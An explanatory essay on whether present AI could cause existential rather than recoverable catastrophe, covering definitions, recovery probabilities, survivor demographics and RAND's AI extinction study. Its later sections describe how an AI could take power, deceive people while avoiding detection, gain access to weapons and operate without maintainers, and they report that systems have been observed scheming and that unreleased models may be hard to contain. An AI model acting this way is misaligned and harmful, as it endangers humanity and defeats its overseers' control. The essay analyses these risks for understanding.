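# Could risks from present AI capability be existential, or only recoverable?

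## What makes a catastrophe existential, and what counts as present AI

An existential catastrophe is an event or process that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Permanence sets it apart from other disasters, and the number of deaths is a poor guide to whether a disaster is existential. Suppose an engineered virus kills a billion people, about one in eight of those now alive. Governments fall and harvests fail across several continents, but the survivors rebuild over the next century. Now suppose a small group takes control of every major state with little bloodshed, and no later generation ever governs itself again. The virus would be among the worst disasters in human history, but only the takeover would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never recover from it.

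Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) cover both permanent and recoverable harm. Whether the AI of December 2026 could contribute to permanent harm without advancing further depends on what "existential" means and what "present AI" includes.

### Definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), sorted dangers by how many people they reach and by whether the victims can recover. An endurable danger may do enormous damage but leaves people able to recover or cope, while a terminal one kills or irreversibly cripples them. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom gave the example of a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade. He called it extremely horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover, though it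 might well be terminal for the groups it persecuted.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, revised the definition of an existential risk to one that threatens either the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and drastic destruction ...". *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) explains the word "premature". Humanity must die out eventually, at the latest with the heat death of the universe, and an extinction that comes as late as physics allows is not a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision. Bostrom kept the phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than *Homo sapiens* so that evolving into another species would not count as a disaster in itself.

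Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, gives a shorter definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and names three endpoints. Extinction requires killing everyone or leaving fewer survivors than the minimum viable population, the smallest group from which a species can be expected to persist. In an unrecoverable collapse, industrial civilisation is lost and the survivors never rebuild it. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives in a terrible form that it cannot leave. This last endpoint involves lock-in, a state of the world, such as a regime or a set of values, that can no longer be changed from within. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a similar list, but their third endpoint is permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose any real influence over their future.

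Ord deliberately leaves vague how much of humanity's potential must be lost for a catastrophe to be existential. He includes cases where minor kinds of flourishing or a remote chance of recovery remain, so long as the greater part of that potential is gone. The research organisation Convergence Analysis, comparing the two philosophers' definitions, suggests adding "the vast majority" to Ord's wording to make this clear. Greaves suggests that a loss of 90 per cent of the future's expected value would be a sensible cut-off, and that 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

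"Global catastrophe" is a looser term for very great harm across the world, whether or not humanity later recovers. It covers both the billion-death pandemic and a pandemic that kills everybody. Usage varies, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves "catastrophic" for disasters that affect roughly 10 per cent or more of the world's population and from which recovery remains possible.

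Some critics reject lost potential as a yardstick altogether. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that it rests on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not hold (roughly, that value adds up across lives, that humanity should transcend its biology, and that the far future counts heavily). Their objection is strongest against a borderline case in Bostrom's scheme. In 2013 he counted as existential a plateau on which humanity lives on indefinitely, somewhat above today's level, but never approaches the greatest feasible control over nature. Someone who thinks a stable and modestly equipped world would be a fine outcome has little reason to call that a catastrophe.

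This complaint applies less to extinction, collapse without recovery and inescapable tyranny, though people do not fully agree even about these. Greaves notes that on some views in population ethics, premature extinction may not be enormously bad. She expects people who hold such views to still count a permanent totalitarian takeover as existential. The definitions do not settle the further moral question of how much more a permanent loss should weigh than a recoverable one.

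### Permanent loss without a visible disaster

None of these definitions requires a sudden event. Writing about climate change, Ord placed the catastrophe at the moment when humanity's potential is destroyed, even if the deaths come much later, so his estimates for the next hundred years concern the point of no return. He also allowed for losses that hurt nobody at first. He compared these to parents deciding not to educate their child. The child does not suffer that day, but a bad life may already be settled. According to Convergence Analysis, Ord's examples include worlds that people would choose, such as one that forever fails to recognise some form of injustice, or one in which humans deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel.

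Sienicki and Sienicki describe how delegation could gradually lead to an existential catastrophe. People and institutions hand decisions to automated systems because the systems seem more capable or more reliable. Each handover may be reasonable, but together they can weaken the institutions through which humans challenge decisions or change objectives, until officials keep their formal authority but have no effective influence. People routinely delegate tasks while keeping the power to take them back, so the loss becomes existential only when every realistic way of taking back control has disappeared.

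People living through a permanent loss may not know that it is permanent. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that takes over the world and, thanks to powerful AI, can never fall. Only its inner core knows this. Everyone else keeps organising resistance for as long as humanity lasts, and their hope is rational given the evidence they have.

The case affects how we should define an existential catastrophe. If it is an event that in fact deprives humanity of most of its future, nobody outside the inner core can be sure that one has occurred. In ordinary cases nobody can, because a regime that looks permanent may still collapse. If it is an event that greatly reduces the future's *expected* value, a takeover that will very probably last for ever qualifies on the day it happens. Greaves leans towards the expected-value definition. The advantage of defining the term by the actual outcome is that it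 reserves the term for permanent losses and expresses the uncertainty as a probability, which people can debate openly.

### The chance of no recovery

That probability is the chance of no recovery (*q*), meaning the chance that a given catastrophe, once it has happened, is permanent. It gives a simple decomposition.

chance of existential catastrophe = chance of the catastrophe × *q*

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) had already broken extinction risk down in this way, as *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*. Here *c* is the chance that a danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* the chance that the catastrophe becomes global despite the response, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe causes extinction. Halving any factor halves the total, but cutting *c* by a fixed amount, say 0.1, lowers the total by only 0.1 × *g* × *e*, which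 is very little when *e* is tiny. The shorter formula combines *c* and *g* into the chance of the catastrophe and broadens *e* into *q*, which covers collapse and dystopia as well as extinction.

Loose wording easily hides the difference between the two factors. Convergence Analysis gives the example of a model by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who assumed that each global pandemic arising from a certain kind of research has a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Any global pandemic carries some risk of extinction, however small, so the figure makes sense only as an estimate of the chance that such a pandemic ends in extinction, which is *q* for that one endpoint.

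To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an engineered pandemic that kills a billion people has a 2 per cent chance of happening over a decade, and that *q* is 1 per cent. The chance of an existential catastrophe by this route is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. If AI tools triple the chance of the pandemic to 6 per cent without changing *q*, expected deaths rise from 20 million to 60 million, and the existential chance triples to 0.0006, about 1 in 1,700. Humanity still recovers from 99 out of 100 such pandemics. A seizure of world power with the original 2 per cent chance and a *q* of 90 per cent has an existential chance of 0.018, thirty times that of the AI-assisted pandemic.

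Present AI could therefore add a great deal of danger by raising the chance of catastrophe, even if *q* stayed the same. It could also raise *q* by making a pathogen harder to survive, or lower it by helping survivors rebuild. Because *q* is an average over the disasters that might occur, it can shift even when the prospects of recovering from each disaster stay the same, so comparisons have to use the product of *q* and the chance of catastrophe. If the extra pandemics in the example are mostly crude ones with a *q* of 0.1 per cent, the average *q* falls from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent, yet the existential chance rises from 0.0002 to 0.00024. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the reverse can happen with safeguards, since a measure that stops only the more recoverable disasters raises the average *q* of those that remain while lowering the total risk.

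They also add a term that the short formula omits, for permanent endpoints that people reach without a catastrophe. This term covers gradual disempowerment but not a coup, where the takeover itself can be treated as the catastrophe and *q* as the chance that it never ends. A recoverable disaster may also be an existential risk factor, meaning that it makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself.

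*q* is much harder to estimate than to state. A society might survive the virus and rebuild its industry but still not recover, because its emergency government never gives up power. A long dark age wouldn't prove that the loss was permanent either, since, as Sienicki and Sienicki stress, failure to recover by some date doesn't show that recovery will never happen. Bostrom argued in 2013 that one might expect even a completely collapsed civilisation to rise again eventually, so anyone who predicts permanent collapse needs to explain why it would not. Justifying a high *q* therefore requires identifying a mechanism that keeps working against recovery, and a high death toll alone is not enough.

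### Present capability in December 2026

Present capability means what AI systems existing in December 2026 can do, including what they could do with wider use and better tools, but not what stronger models trained later could do.

The best-known measure of released models' capability is METR's time horizon. The evaluation nonprofit defines it as the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. They are weaker where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on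 Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

The growth rate of time horizons is more trustworthy than their exact length in hours. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's method in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures from inside the companies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work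 and 41 times as long as Google's. For judging misuse, this gap between tidy and messy work may matter more than the estimated horizon, because someone trying to make a pathogen or run a police state gets slower and more ambiguous feedback than an attacker breaking into a computer, who knows at once whether the attempt succeeded.

Laboratories also hold stronger models that the public cannot use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, draws on more than two dozen sources. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) summarises that reporting, saying the sources described internal systems far more capable than anything Anthropic or OpenAI has released, some of them impossible to contain or control even during internal testing. Because these systems already exist,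 they are part of present capability. METR's results for public models therefore give a lower bound on that capability, and outsiders know much less about its upper limit.

Some staff at AI companies want their employers to stop training more powerful models. Even if they did, the effects of existing models could still grow. More people would learn to use them well, and engineers would connect them to more databases, laboratories and weapons. A government that can use a model to read a sample of its citizens' messages could, with enough additional chips, use the same model to read all of them. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a narrow ability can become consequential when it works through a powerful interface, and that several moderate abilities may together produce effective action in a suitable workflow.

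A superhuman misaligned system, meaning an AI that outperforms people at nearly everything and pursues goals they did not intend, would be more capable than public evidence shows present AI to be. Existing models may help developers reach that point sooner. A November METR study, mentioned in Newsroom America, suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Harm from a successor still counts as a result of further advance, even if a model from December 2026 wrote most of the successor's code.

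## What killing everyone would require

Extinction is the easiest permanent outcome to define, but a disaster can kill almost everyone and still fall far short of it. One that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, about the population of San Francisco. At 99.999 per cent there would be about 80,000 survivors, and at 99.9999 per cent about 8,000. Seven disasters in a row, each killing nine in ten of the people still alive, would leave about 800.

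Each of those steps would probably be harder than the one before. A disaster first kills the people it reaches most easily, so the survivors are increasingly those who live on islands or in remote valleys, or who are naturally resistant to the disease. Whether humanity dies out then depends on how small a group can found a lasting population, and on whether any group that size can survive without industrial society.

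### How few people are enough

Biologists don't agree on the minimum viable population of humans. A common starting point is a rule of thumb for animals in general, which Franklin proposed in 1980. Under this rule, an effective population of at least 50 avoids damage from inbreeding in the short term, and one of at least 500 keeps enough genetic variety to adapt over the long term. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters in England and Wales, describes a dispute over whether to double both numbers.

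The effective size of a population is usually much smaller than its headcount, because some members are too young or too old to breed and others leave no offspring. Across 102 species it averages about a tenth of the headcount, according to figures cited in *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes*. Franklin's thresholds therefore correspond to headcounts of roughly 500 and 5,000. The same paper cites estimates of minimum viable size for 102 vertebrate populations, with a median of 5,816 adults and a mean of 7,316.

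People who design hypothetical starships have studied how few humans can sustain a population, since a voyage could last centuries. *Computing the minimal crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) simulated a 6,300-year voyage and found that 98 people were enough for every simulated crew to arrive. With 25 breeding couples and a ban on inbreeding, about half the crews died out.

In the simulation's less successful runs, women were limited to an average of two children, born between the ages of 35 and 40. A crew of 150 died out after about a tenth of the journey, and a crew of 14,000 lasted only until about year 1300. Both failed because too few children were born, and starting with more people only delayed the end. When the simulation allowed more births whenever numbers fell, and widened the age range, a crew of 150 could last the whole voyage.

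Unlike these crews, survivors of a catastrophe would not have been picked for their health or unrelated ancestry, and no official would manage their marriages, but they would have a planet to spread across and no limit on family size. Such differences help explain why published estimates for a founding population vary so widely. *World ships* (2020) lists seven, and *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) concludes from their varying assumptions that "no universal founding number follows". Conservation planners have the same trouble with animals. According to *Biological and Sociopolitical Sources of Uncertainty in Population Viability Analysis*, estimates of minimum viable population shift a great deal with small changes to a model.

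Luisa Rodriguez, who studied whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction, uses a range of 100 to 1,000 people for the minimum population, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. She adds that a smaller population would not necessarily die out. By one estimate, today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, yet their numbers grew rapidly. The comparison is imperfect, because those 350 people lived among much larger populations and did not have to rebuild a food supply.

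The disagreement matters less than the range of estimates suggests, because even 14,000 people are fewer than one in every 500,000 now alive. If a disaster left hundreds of thousands of people alive, genetics would rarely determine whether humanity survived, so long as enough of them could eat and eventually meet.

### Three catastrophes

Rodriguez assumes that a catastrophe has already happened and asks whether the survivors would all die within about a generation. She defines collapse as the simultaneous failure, for more than six months, of nearly all the world's industrial food, water and power systems, along with transport, telecommunications and effective government. She leaves out later catastrophes and long stagnation, so her results cover only one part of *q*, the chance of no recovery.

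In her mildest case, half of humanity dies, perhaps in a pandemic, while buildings, roads and the climate remain intact. She doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere, since four billion people could probably keep essential systems running in some regions. If it did collapse, she expects fighting over food to reduce the survivors to 10–100 million. Leftover supplies would then last a year to a decade. During this "grace period", people could learn to farm, fish or hunt. One to two billion people already live by subsistence farming. She judges extinction in this case exceedingly unlikely.

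Readers of the study disagreed about how bad this case would be. One argued that halving the population also halves the need for food, and that the survivors could farm the better half of the land with more machinery than they needed. Another replied that workers might stay home during such a deadly pandemic, and that industry could fail for lack of staff even if its equipment was intact. In either case, far more people would remain alive than the species needs to survive.

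In her middle case, 90 per cent of people die, much of the world's infrastructure is destroyed and the climate cools, as might happen in a large nuclear war. The 800 million initial survivors face famine and violence, and she expects between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of them to survive. The cooling would be uneven, so farming could continue in parts of the Southern Hemisphere, and people elsewhere could fish. She calls extinction very unlikely. One reader, who said this meant a 1 to 10 per cent chance, thought that was too high, because the world had about 800 million people in 1750 and today's survivors would know far more about growing food.

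The most severe case kills 99.99 per cent, through something like a war fought with both nuclear and biological weapons. Food stocks would no longer be scarce for the 800,000 people left, although much of the food would spoil before anyone ate it. The new danger is isolation. If the survivors lived in bands of ten, each band might be too small to last, but Rodriguez estimates that it would typically have to search an area only about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Roads, rivers and abandoned cities would draw people to the same places, and fires on high ground or salvaged radios could help them make contact. She concludes that extinction is still fairly unlikely. (One sentence in her discussion has "fairly likely", which a reader flagged as a slip, and both her summary and the end of the case have "unlikely".)

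There is some historical evidence against this optimism. More than a hundred members of the Franklin Expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for millennia, because they lacked the Inuit's hunting methods. Other well-equipped explorers starved in milder places. Rodriguez answers that survivors of a modern collapse would have books, tools and time. She looked in a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that would have saved the explorers and found almost all of it. That is reassuring about information but less so about skill, since people who have read how to farm may still fail to grow enough food.

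In the third case, she worries mainly that natural disasters might strike the survivors more often or harder than she assumes, and that groups might avoid one another for fear of infection. She suspects the population would first fall to tens of thousands. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 initial survivors, even without damage to infrastructure or the climate. She bases this guess on modest research, having spent about an hour on each of the main questions in the third case, and describes the whole study as a first step.

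The location of the survivors matters as much as their number. Eighty thousand people in one city could die in a single epidemic or famine. In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez pictures groups of about 5,000 in many different places. These survivors would all die only if disaster struck every group.

### When groups fail together

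Rodriguez tests her optimism with a deliberately pessimistic calculation. She assumes that 8 million people survive, ten times as many as in her worst case, in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 0.03 per cent.

0.99^800 ≈ 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000

On average, eight groups would survive. Extinction would require every group to fail, which rarely happens by chance alone when eight are expected to survive. If only 800,000 people were left, in 800 groups of 1,000, the average would still be eight, although a 99 per cent failure rate is more plausible for groups that small.

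The result depends heavily on how many separate groups people live in. If the same 8 million people lived in 80 groups of 100,000, each with a 99 per cent chance of failing, the chance of extinction would be 45 per cent. With eight groups of a million and the same failure rate, it would be 92 per cent. Rodriguez does not believe that groups so large would be that likely to fail. The table shows how the chance of extinction changes with both assumptions.

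| Independent groups | Each has a 99% chance of dying out | Each has a 90% chance | Each has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | about 1 in 3,000 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 80 | 45% | about 1 in 5,000 | practically zero |
| 8 | 92% | 43% | 17% |

The table also shows how the risk changes when groups survive or perish together. If the 800 groups live in 80 regions, ten to a region, and all the groups in a region share the same fate, there are only 80 independent chances of survival. The risk that every group dies then rises from 1 in 3,000 to 45 per cent, although each group is as likely to survive as before.

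A danger common to all the groups raises the chance of extinction. Suppose some event has a 1 per cent chance of killing every group at once, the groups otherwise die out independently, and each group's overall chance of dying out is still 99 per cent. The chance of extinction is then slightly over 1 per cent, about thirty times the original answer. Adding more groups cannot bring it below 1 per cent, because the common event would kill them all.

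Uncertainty about how hostile the world would be after such a catastrophe can have the same effect as a danger shared by all the groups, because if one group's prospects are worse than expected, the others' probably are too. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that conditions are so bad that each group has a 99.99 per cent chance of failing, and a 90 per cent chance that they are just enough better to keep the average failure rate at 99 per cent. The chance of extinction becomes about 9 per cent, nearly three hundred times the original figure, and almost all of it comes from the case where conditions are terrible.

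Rodriguez acknowledges that her calculation would be too optimistic if the groups' fates were correlated, and she gives reasons to expect both more and less correlation. Distance and the loss of transport would keep a local epidemic or drought from spreading, and groups would differ in their skills, surroundings and how well they cooperated. But global cooling would affect everyone to some degree, a regional disaster could strike many groups together, and survivors everywhere might share the same shock and distrust. The case that some people would survive is therefore strong if the original disaster is uneven and then subsides. The calculation is much less reassuring if the cause of the first deaths persists everywhere, or if someone deliberately targets the survivors.

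### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

The deliberate pursuit of survivors is central to *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study published in May 2025 by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count catastrophes that left survivors. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, summarised the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

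One convincing scenario would have disproved the hypothesis, but failing to find one would be much weaker evidence for it, because the team looked at only three kinds of threat and a more capable system might use something else.

The RAND team's clearest finding was on nuclear weapons, where it found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction. In summarizing the work, Vermeer assumes that an AI somehow launches all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The explosions, fallout and subsequent cooling would kill enormous numbers of people but most likely leave some alive, because humans are so numerous and widely scattered.

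The RAND team was less sure about pathogens. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) quotes RAND as saying that it could not determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out. Vermeer goes slightly further, calling pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle in both accounts is that some people would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, so an AI would have to find and kill the communities that the disease had missed.

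RAND concluded that making ordinary global warming worse would not cause extinction, since people could move as far as the poles if necessary, but that deliberately releasing vast amounts of much more powerful greenhouse gases could leave nowhere habitable. The Sociable quotes RAND as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". RAND was more confident that everyone could die in this scenario than in any other it considered, but it acknowledged that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental.

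The three verdicts consider each threat in isolation, but RAND recognised that a capable adversary might combine threats. No single method would then have to kill everyone, and a population reduced by one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next, even if it was large enough to recover. This is a serious qualification because Rodriguez's argument depends on survivors' circumstances differing enough that one cause cannot kill them all, and an adversary could use different causes in different places.

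RAND identified four things an AI would need in any of these scenarios. It would need extinction as its objective. It would need access to the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories. It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping while avoiding detection. It would also have to keep operating after its human maintainers were gone, since it would still have survivors to find. According to Scientific American, the team concluded that an AI lacking any of the four would fail, and Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all of them, perhaps by accident.

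RAND's requirement of an extinction objective seems to conflict with Sienicki and Sienicki's central claim that catastrophic AI risk does not depend on any explicit intention to harm humanity. Much of the disagreement comes from the different outcomes they consider. Sienicki and Sienicki include irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, which could follow from negligence or competition. RAND considered only the death of every person by three particular means, and it is hard to see how anyone would track down remote communities by mistake. RAND's requirement may still be too strict for future systems, because an AI that transformed the planet for some other purpose could make it uninhabitable without having human extinction as a goal.

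Surviving without people is the hardest of RAND's requirements for present AI to meet. A person who wanted to kill everyone could give an AI that objective, and Vermeer notes that developers have already observed that their systems can scheme and deceive. But AI depends on power stations, data centres and supply chains that people operate. The Sociable reports that in RAND's pathogen scenario, this infrastructure would "almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. A model that is better at mathematics or programming still needs electricity, so progress in language models since May 2025 does not by itself remove this obstacle.

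A human group that used AI as a tool would not need the AI to outlast humanity, because the group could lose access to its computers after doing the damage. But it would still have to reach the survivors while the transport and communications it relied on were failing. Present AI could make the initial deaths more likely without giving the group a way to kill everyone who remained.

### Taking control first

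The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND chose the wrong test. Conquerors rarely kill everyone they want to rule. They show enough strength to convince people that further resistance is useless. In May 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or one in 7,800 of the country's 9 million inhabitants. An AI that took control in a similar way could later cause extinction by whatever means it chose, with no deadline.

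The Observatory adds that an AI might need little violence even at the start. It could steal money and hire people, or shape people's beliefs until few wanted to resist. RAND's three scenarios don't include an AI that gains power first and kills people afterwards, if at all.

The survivors in RAND's study are evidence against extinction, but not evidence that humanity would keep its freedom. This is a strong objection to using the study as a general reassurance about AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. By Ord's definition, a permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if the AI never killed anybody afterwards.

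The Dutch example is a weaker guide to how easily an AI could win, because the number of deaths needed to make people surrender is little evidence of the power needed to threaten them. The Netherlands surrendered to an army that was already in the country and could occupy it, and Germany had the aircraft to make its threat of more bombing credible. The occupation ended after five years, when outside armies defeated Germany. A worldwide takeover would leave no outside army to do the same, but it would also be far harder than conquering one small country.

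The objection does weaken what seemed the firmest obstacle for present AI, its dependence on people. A system that killed its maintainers would soon stop working, but one that ruled them could order them to keep the electricity on and build the machines that would eventually replace them. Dependence on people would then prevent a quick extinction but not a slow one. Those people would still have some power over the system for as long as they could act together in refusing to work.

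RAND's finding still supports the conclusion that present AI systems have no evident way to kill everyone directly and then keep running without people, and that the survivors of a first attack would probably outlast the computers. That is narrower than the claim that present systems pose no extinction risk. RAND did not test whether they could seize and hold power.

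## Whether a collapsed civilisation would recover

A catastrophe that leaves survivors is still existential if their descendants never rebuild industrial civilisation. Past societies usually did rebuild. A Happier World, a video channel, gives several examples in its summary of a chapter by the philosopher William MacAskill. Europe regained its population about two centuries after the Black Death, and Hiroshima about ten years after the atomic bomb. The city of Rome declined in the fifth century and did not pass its ancient peak until the 1930s.

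All of these places had neighbours who kept farming, trading and writing things down. No collapse on record has killed more than a fifth of the world's people, so there is no historical example of a worldwide collapse. Estimates of *q* therefore have to rest on arguments about what rebuilding would require.

### Numbers, industry and the future

"Recovery" can mean that the population grows back, that industry returns, or that humanity regains a future as good as the one it lost. Any of these can fail while the other two succeed.

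A collapsed civilisation could recover in some ways but not others. The survivors' descendants might run factories and laboratories but choose small families, so that the world's population never again exceeds fifty million. Their future could be as good as ours if what matters is how well people live, but not if what matters is the total value of all lives. Alternatively, hundreds of millions of farmers might fill the habitable land again but never industrialise, which would still be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition. Or the world might regain both its population and its industry but have worse institutions than ours forever.

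A rebuilt civilisation could also collapse again. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* describes the future as a series of states, from bare survival through farming and industry to settling other planets, with a probability for each move between them. A society that regains modern technology also regains the means to wreck itself, so humanity may collapse and rebuild several times. If the odds stay the same each time, a collapse harms humanity's long-term prospects only through the chance that it fails to recover. But the odds may worsen, because each civilisation uses up the resources that are easiest to reach. The paper suggests that the first rebuilders would probably have coal and later ones might not, and that phosphorus reserves, which are needed for fertiliser, might run out around the second or third attempt.

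### Rodriguez's estimate for industry

Rodriguez followed her study of extinction with a second one, on whether the survivors' descendants would stagnate until something killed them. She wrote it in 2019 and 2020 and released it as a rough draft more than two years later. She chose a bleak starting point, in which people have lost industry and farming and live by hunting and gathering.

People in several separate regions invented farming within about 5,000 years of one another, after the climate settled at the end of the last glacial period some 11,700 years ago. Rodriguez infers that farming returns quickly wherever the climate allows it. Jehn (2024) is less optimistic in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, arguing that if farming were easy to invent, someone should have done so earlier in the nearly 200,000 years that modern humans lived without it. He accepts that an unsuitable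 climate may explain the delay, in which case he and Rodriguez hardly disagree. Survivors would also have an advantage over the first farmers, because seed vaults and abandoned fields would hold domesticated crops.

Whether a collapsed civilisation would industrialise again is harder to judge, since the industrial revolution happened only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. Rodriguez doesn't think this proves it was a fluke, because by then trade had connected so much of the world that one industrial revolution would spread before a second could begin. Some historians believe that an industrial revolution nearly began in imperial Rome, or in Northern Song China, which had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery. Others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention.

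She deals with this uncertainty by assuming that industrialisation has the same small chance of happening in each year after farming begins. Her best guess is an average wait of 10,000 years, with 90 per cent of cases falling between 500 and 30,000 years. In a more pessimistic version, she supposes that Britain was lucky and that industrialisation would have come so early in only one in ten replays of history. The average wait is then about 90,000 years.

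Survivors should be faster than that, because they would inherit things no early society had. They could melt down scrap metal instead of smelting ore. The first precise metal screw thread took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, but a survivor who found one could use it to cut more. In the 1980s a machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. The world has 2.6 million libraries, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books in a dry climate could last for centuries.

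Leftover objects don't always preserve a skill. Builders largely lost the ability to make concrete structures and didn't recover it until 1824, although the Pantheon stood in Rome throughout. The people of Torres Island in the Pacific lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes and were stuck there for generations. Rodriguez thinks books would prevent such losses, though she grants that they teach practical skills poorly and that small groups tend to lose knowledge because few pupils surpass their teachers. Her longest estimates of the wait for recovery far exceed the life of any book, so survivors would have to use the books within the first few centuries or keep copying them.

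She gives each of these influences a multiplier, where 2 means twice as fast as the first time.

| Influence on the speed of rebuilding | Rodriguez's multiplier |
|---|---|
| Scarcer natural resources, offset by leftover materials | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Surviving knowledge, mainly in books | 1.1 to 2 |
| A healthier and faster-growing population | 1.1 to 3 |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 |
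| Distrust of technology after the disaster | 0.9 to 1 |

The low figures multiply to about 2.7, which she rounds to 3, and the high ones to 90. Dividing her average waits by these numbers gives 100 to 3,700 years on her best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 years on the pessimistic one.

Most of the speed comes from institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method, and Rodriguez calls this part very speculative. She points out that many modern norms and political institutions have ancient roots, but societies that kept farming and writing passed them down, while the survivors in her scenario have gone back to foraging. Without this multiplier, rebuilding would go only 0.5 to 9 times as fast as the first time, so it might take longer.

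Other estimates fall within her range. Jehn gets about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500, by adding up typical times for three steps: 2,000 years to reach settled farming, 2,500 to reach a complex pre-industrial state and 500 to reach modern industry. The second figure comes from a study of 23 regional histories, and the total assumes that conditions are good and no step fails. One reader of Rodriguez's draft argued for only 200 years, because inventing things was the slow part and rebuilders would already know that aeroplanes were possible. China's experience partly supports this, since it cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80 to 25 per cent in 50 years. But Jehn notes that China could borrow from countries that had already industrialised, and after a worldwide collapse there would be none.

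### From waiting times to a probability

Rodriguez estimates the chance of recovery by comparing these waits with the risk of natural extinction. She takes the yearly risk from Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who put it at probably below 1 in 870,000 based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. If industry takes *T* years to return on average, its chance of returning in any year is 1/*T*. The chance that it returns before extinction is then 1/*T* divided by the sum of 1/*T* and the yearly extinction risk.

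chance of recovery = (1/*T*) ÷ (1/*T* + 1/870,000) = 870,000 ÷ (870,000 + *T*)

This formula reproduces her results. Her longest wait is the pessimistic 90,000 years divided by 3, so *T* is 30,000 and the chance of recovery is 870,000 ÷ 900,000, or 97 per cent. Her shortest is 10,000 years divided by 90, so *T* is about 110 and the chance is 99.99 per cent.

She also tries a much higher extinction rate, based on the record of *Homo sapiens* alone. That record is shorter than the whole genus's, and it shows only that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

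| Average wait for industry | Chance of recovery if the yearly extinction risk is 1 in 870,000 | Chance if it is 1 in 14,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 110 years | 99.99% | 99% |
| 3,300 years | 99.6% | 81% |
| 10,000 years | 99% | 58% |
| 30,000 years | 97% | 32% |
| 300,000 years (as slow as the first time) | 74% | 4.5% |

The right-hand column is probably too pessimistic, because the same research puts the risk for *Homo sapiens* at likely less than 1 in 87,000. But even the left-hand column covers only natural dangers, and survivors might also face leftover weapons or a persistent pathogen.

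A more basic limitation is that the formula doesn't allow for permanent stagnation. It gives people a new chance to industrialise every year until they die out, so in the end they either succeed or go extinct. If some obstacle made industry impossible, they would never succeed, however long they survived. A 10 per cent chance of such an obstacle would therefore limit the chance of recovery to at most 90 per cent. Rodriguez's 97 to 99.99 per cent is the chance of recovery assuming no such obstacle exists.

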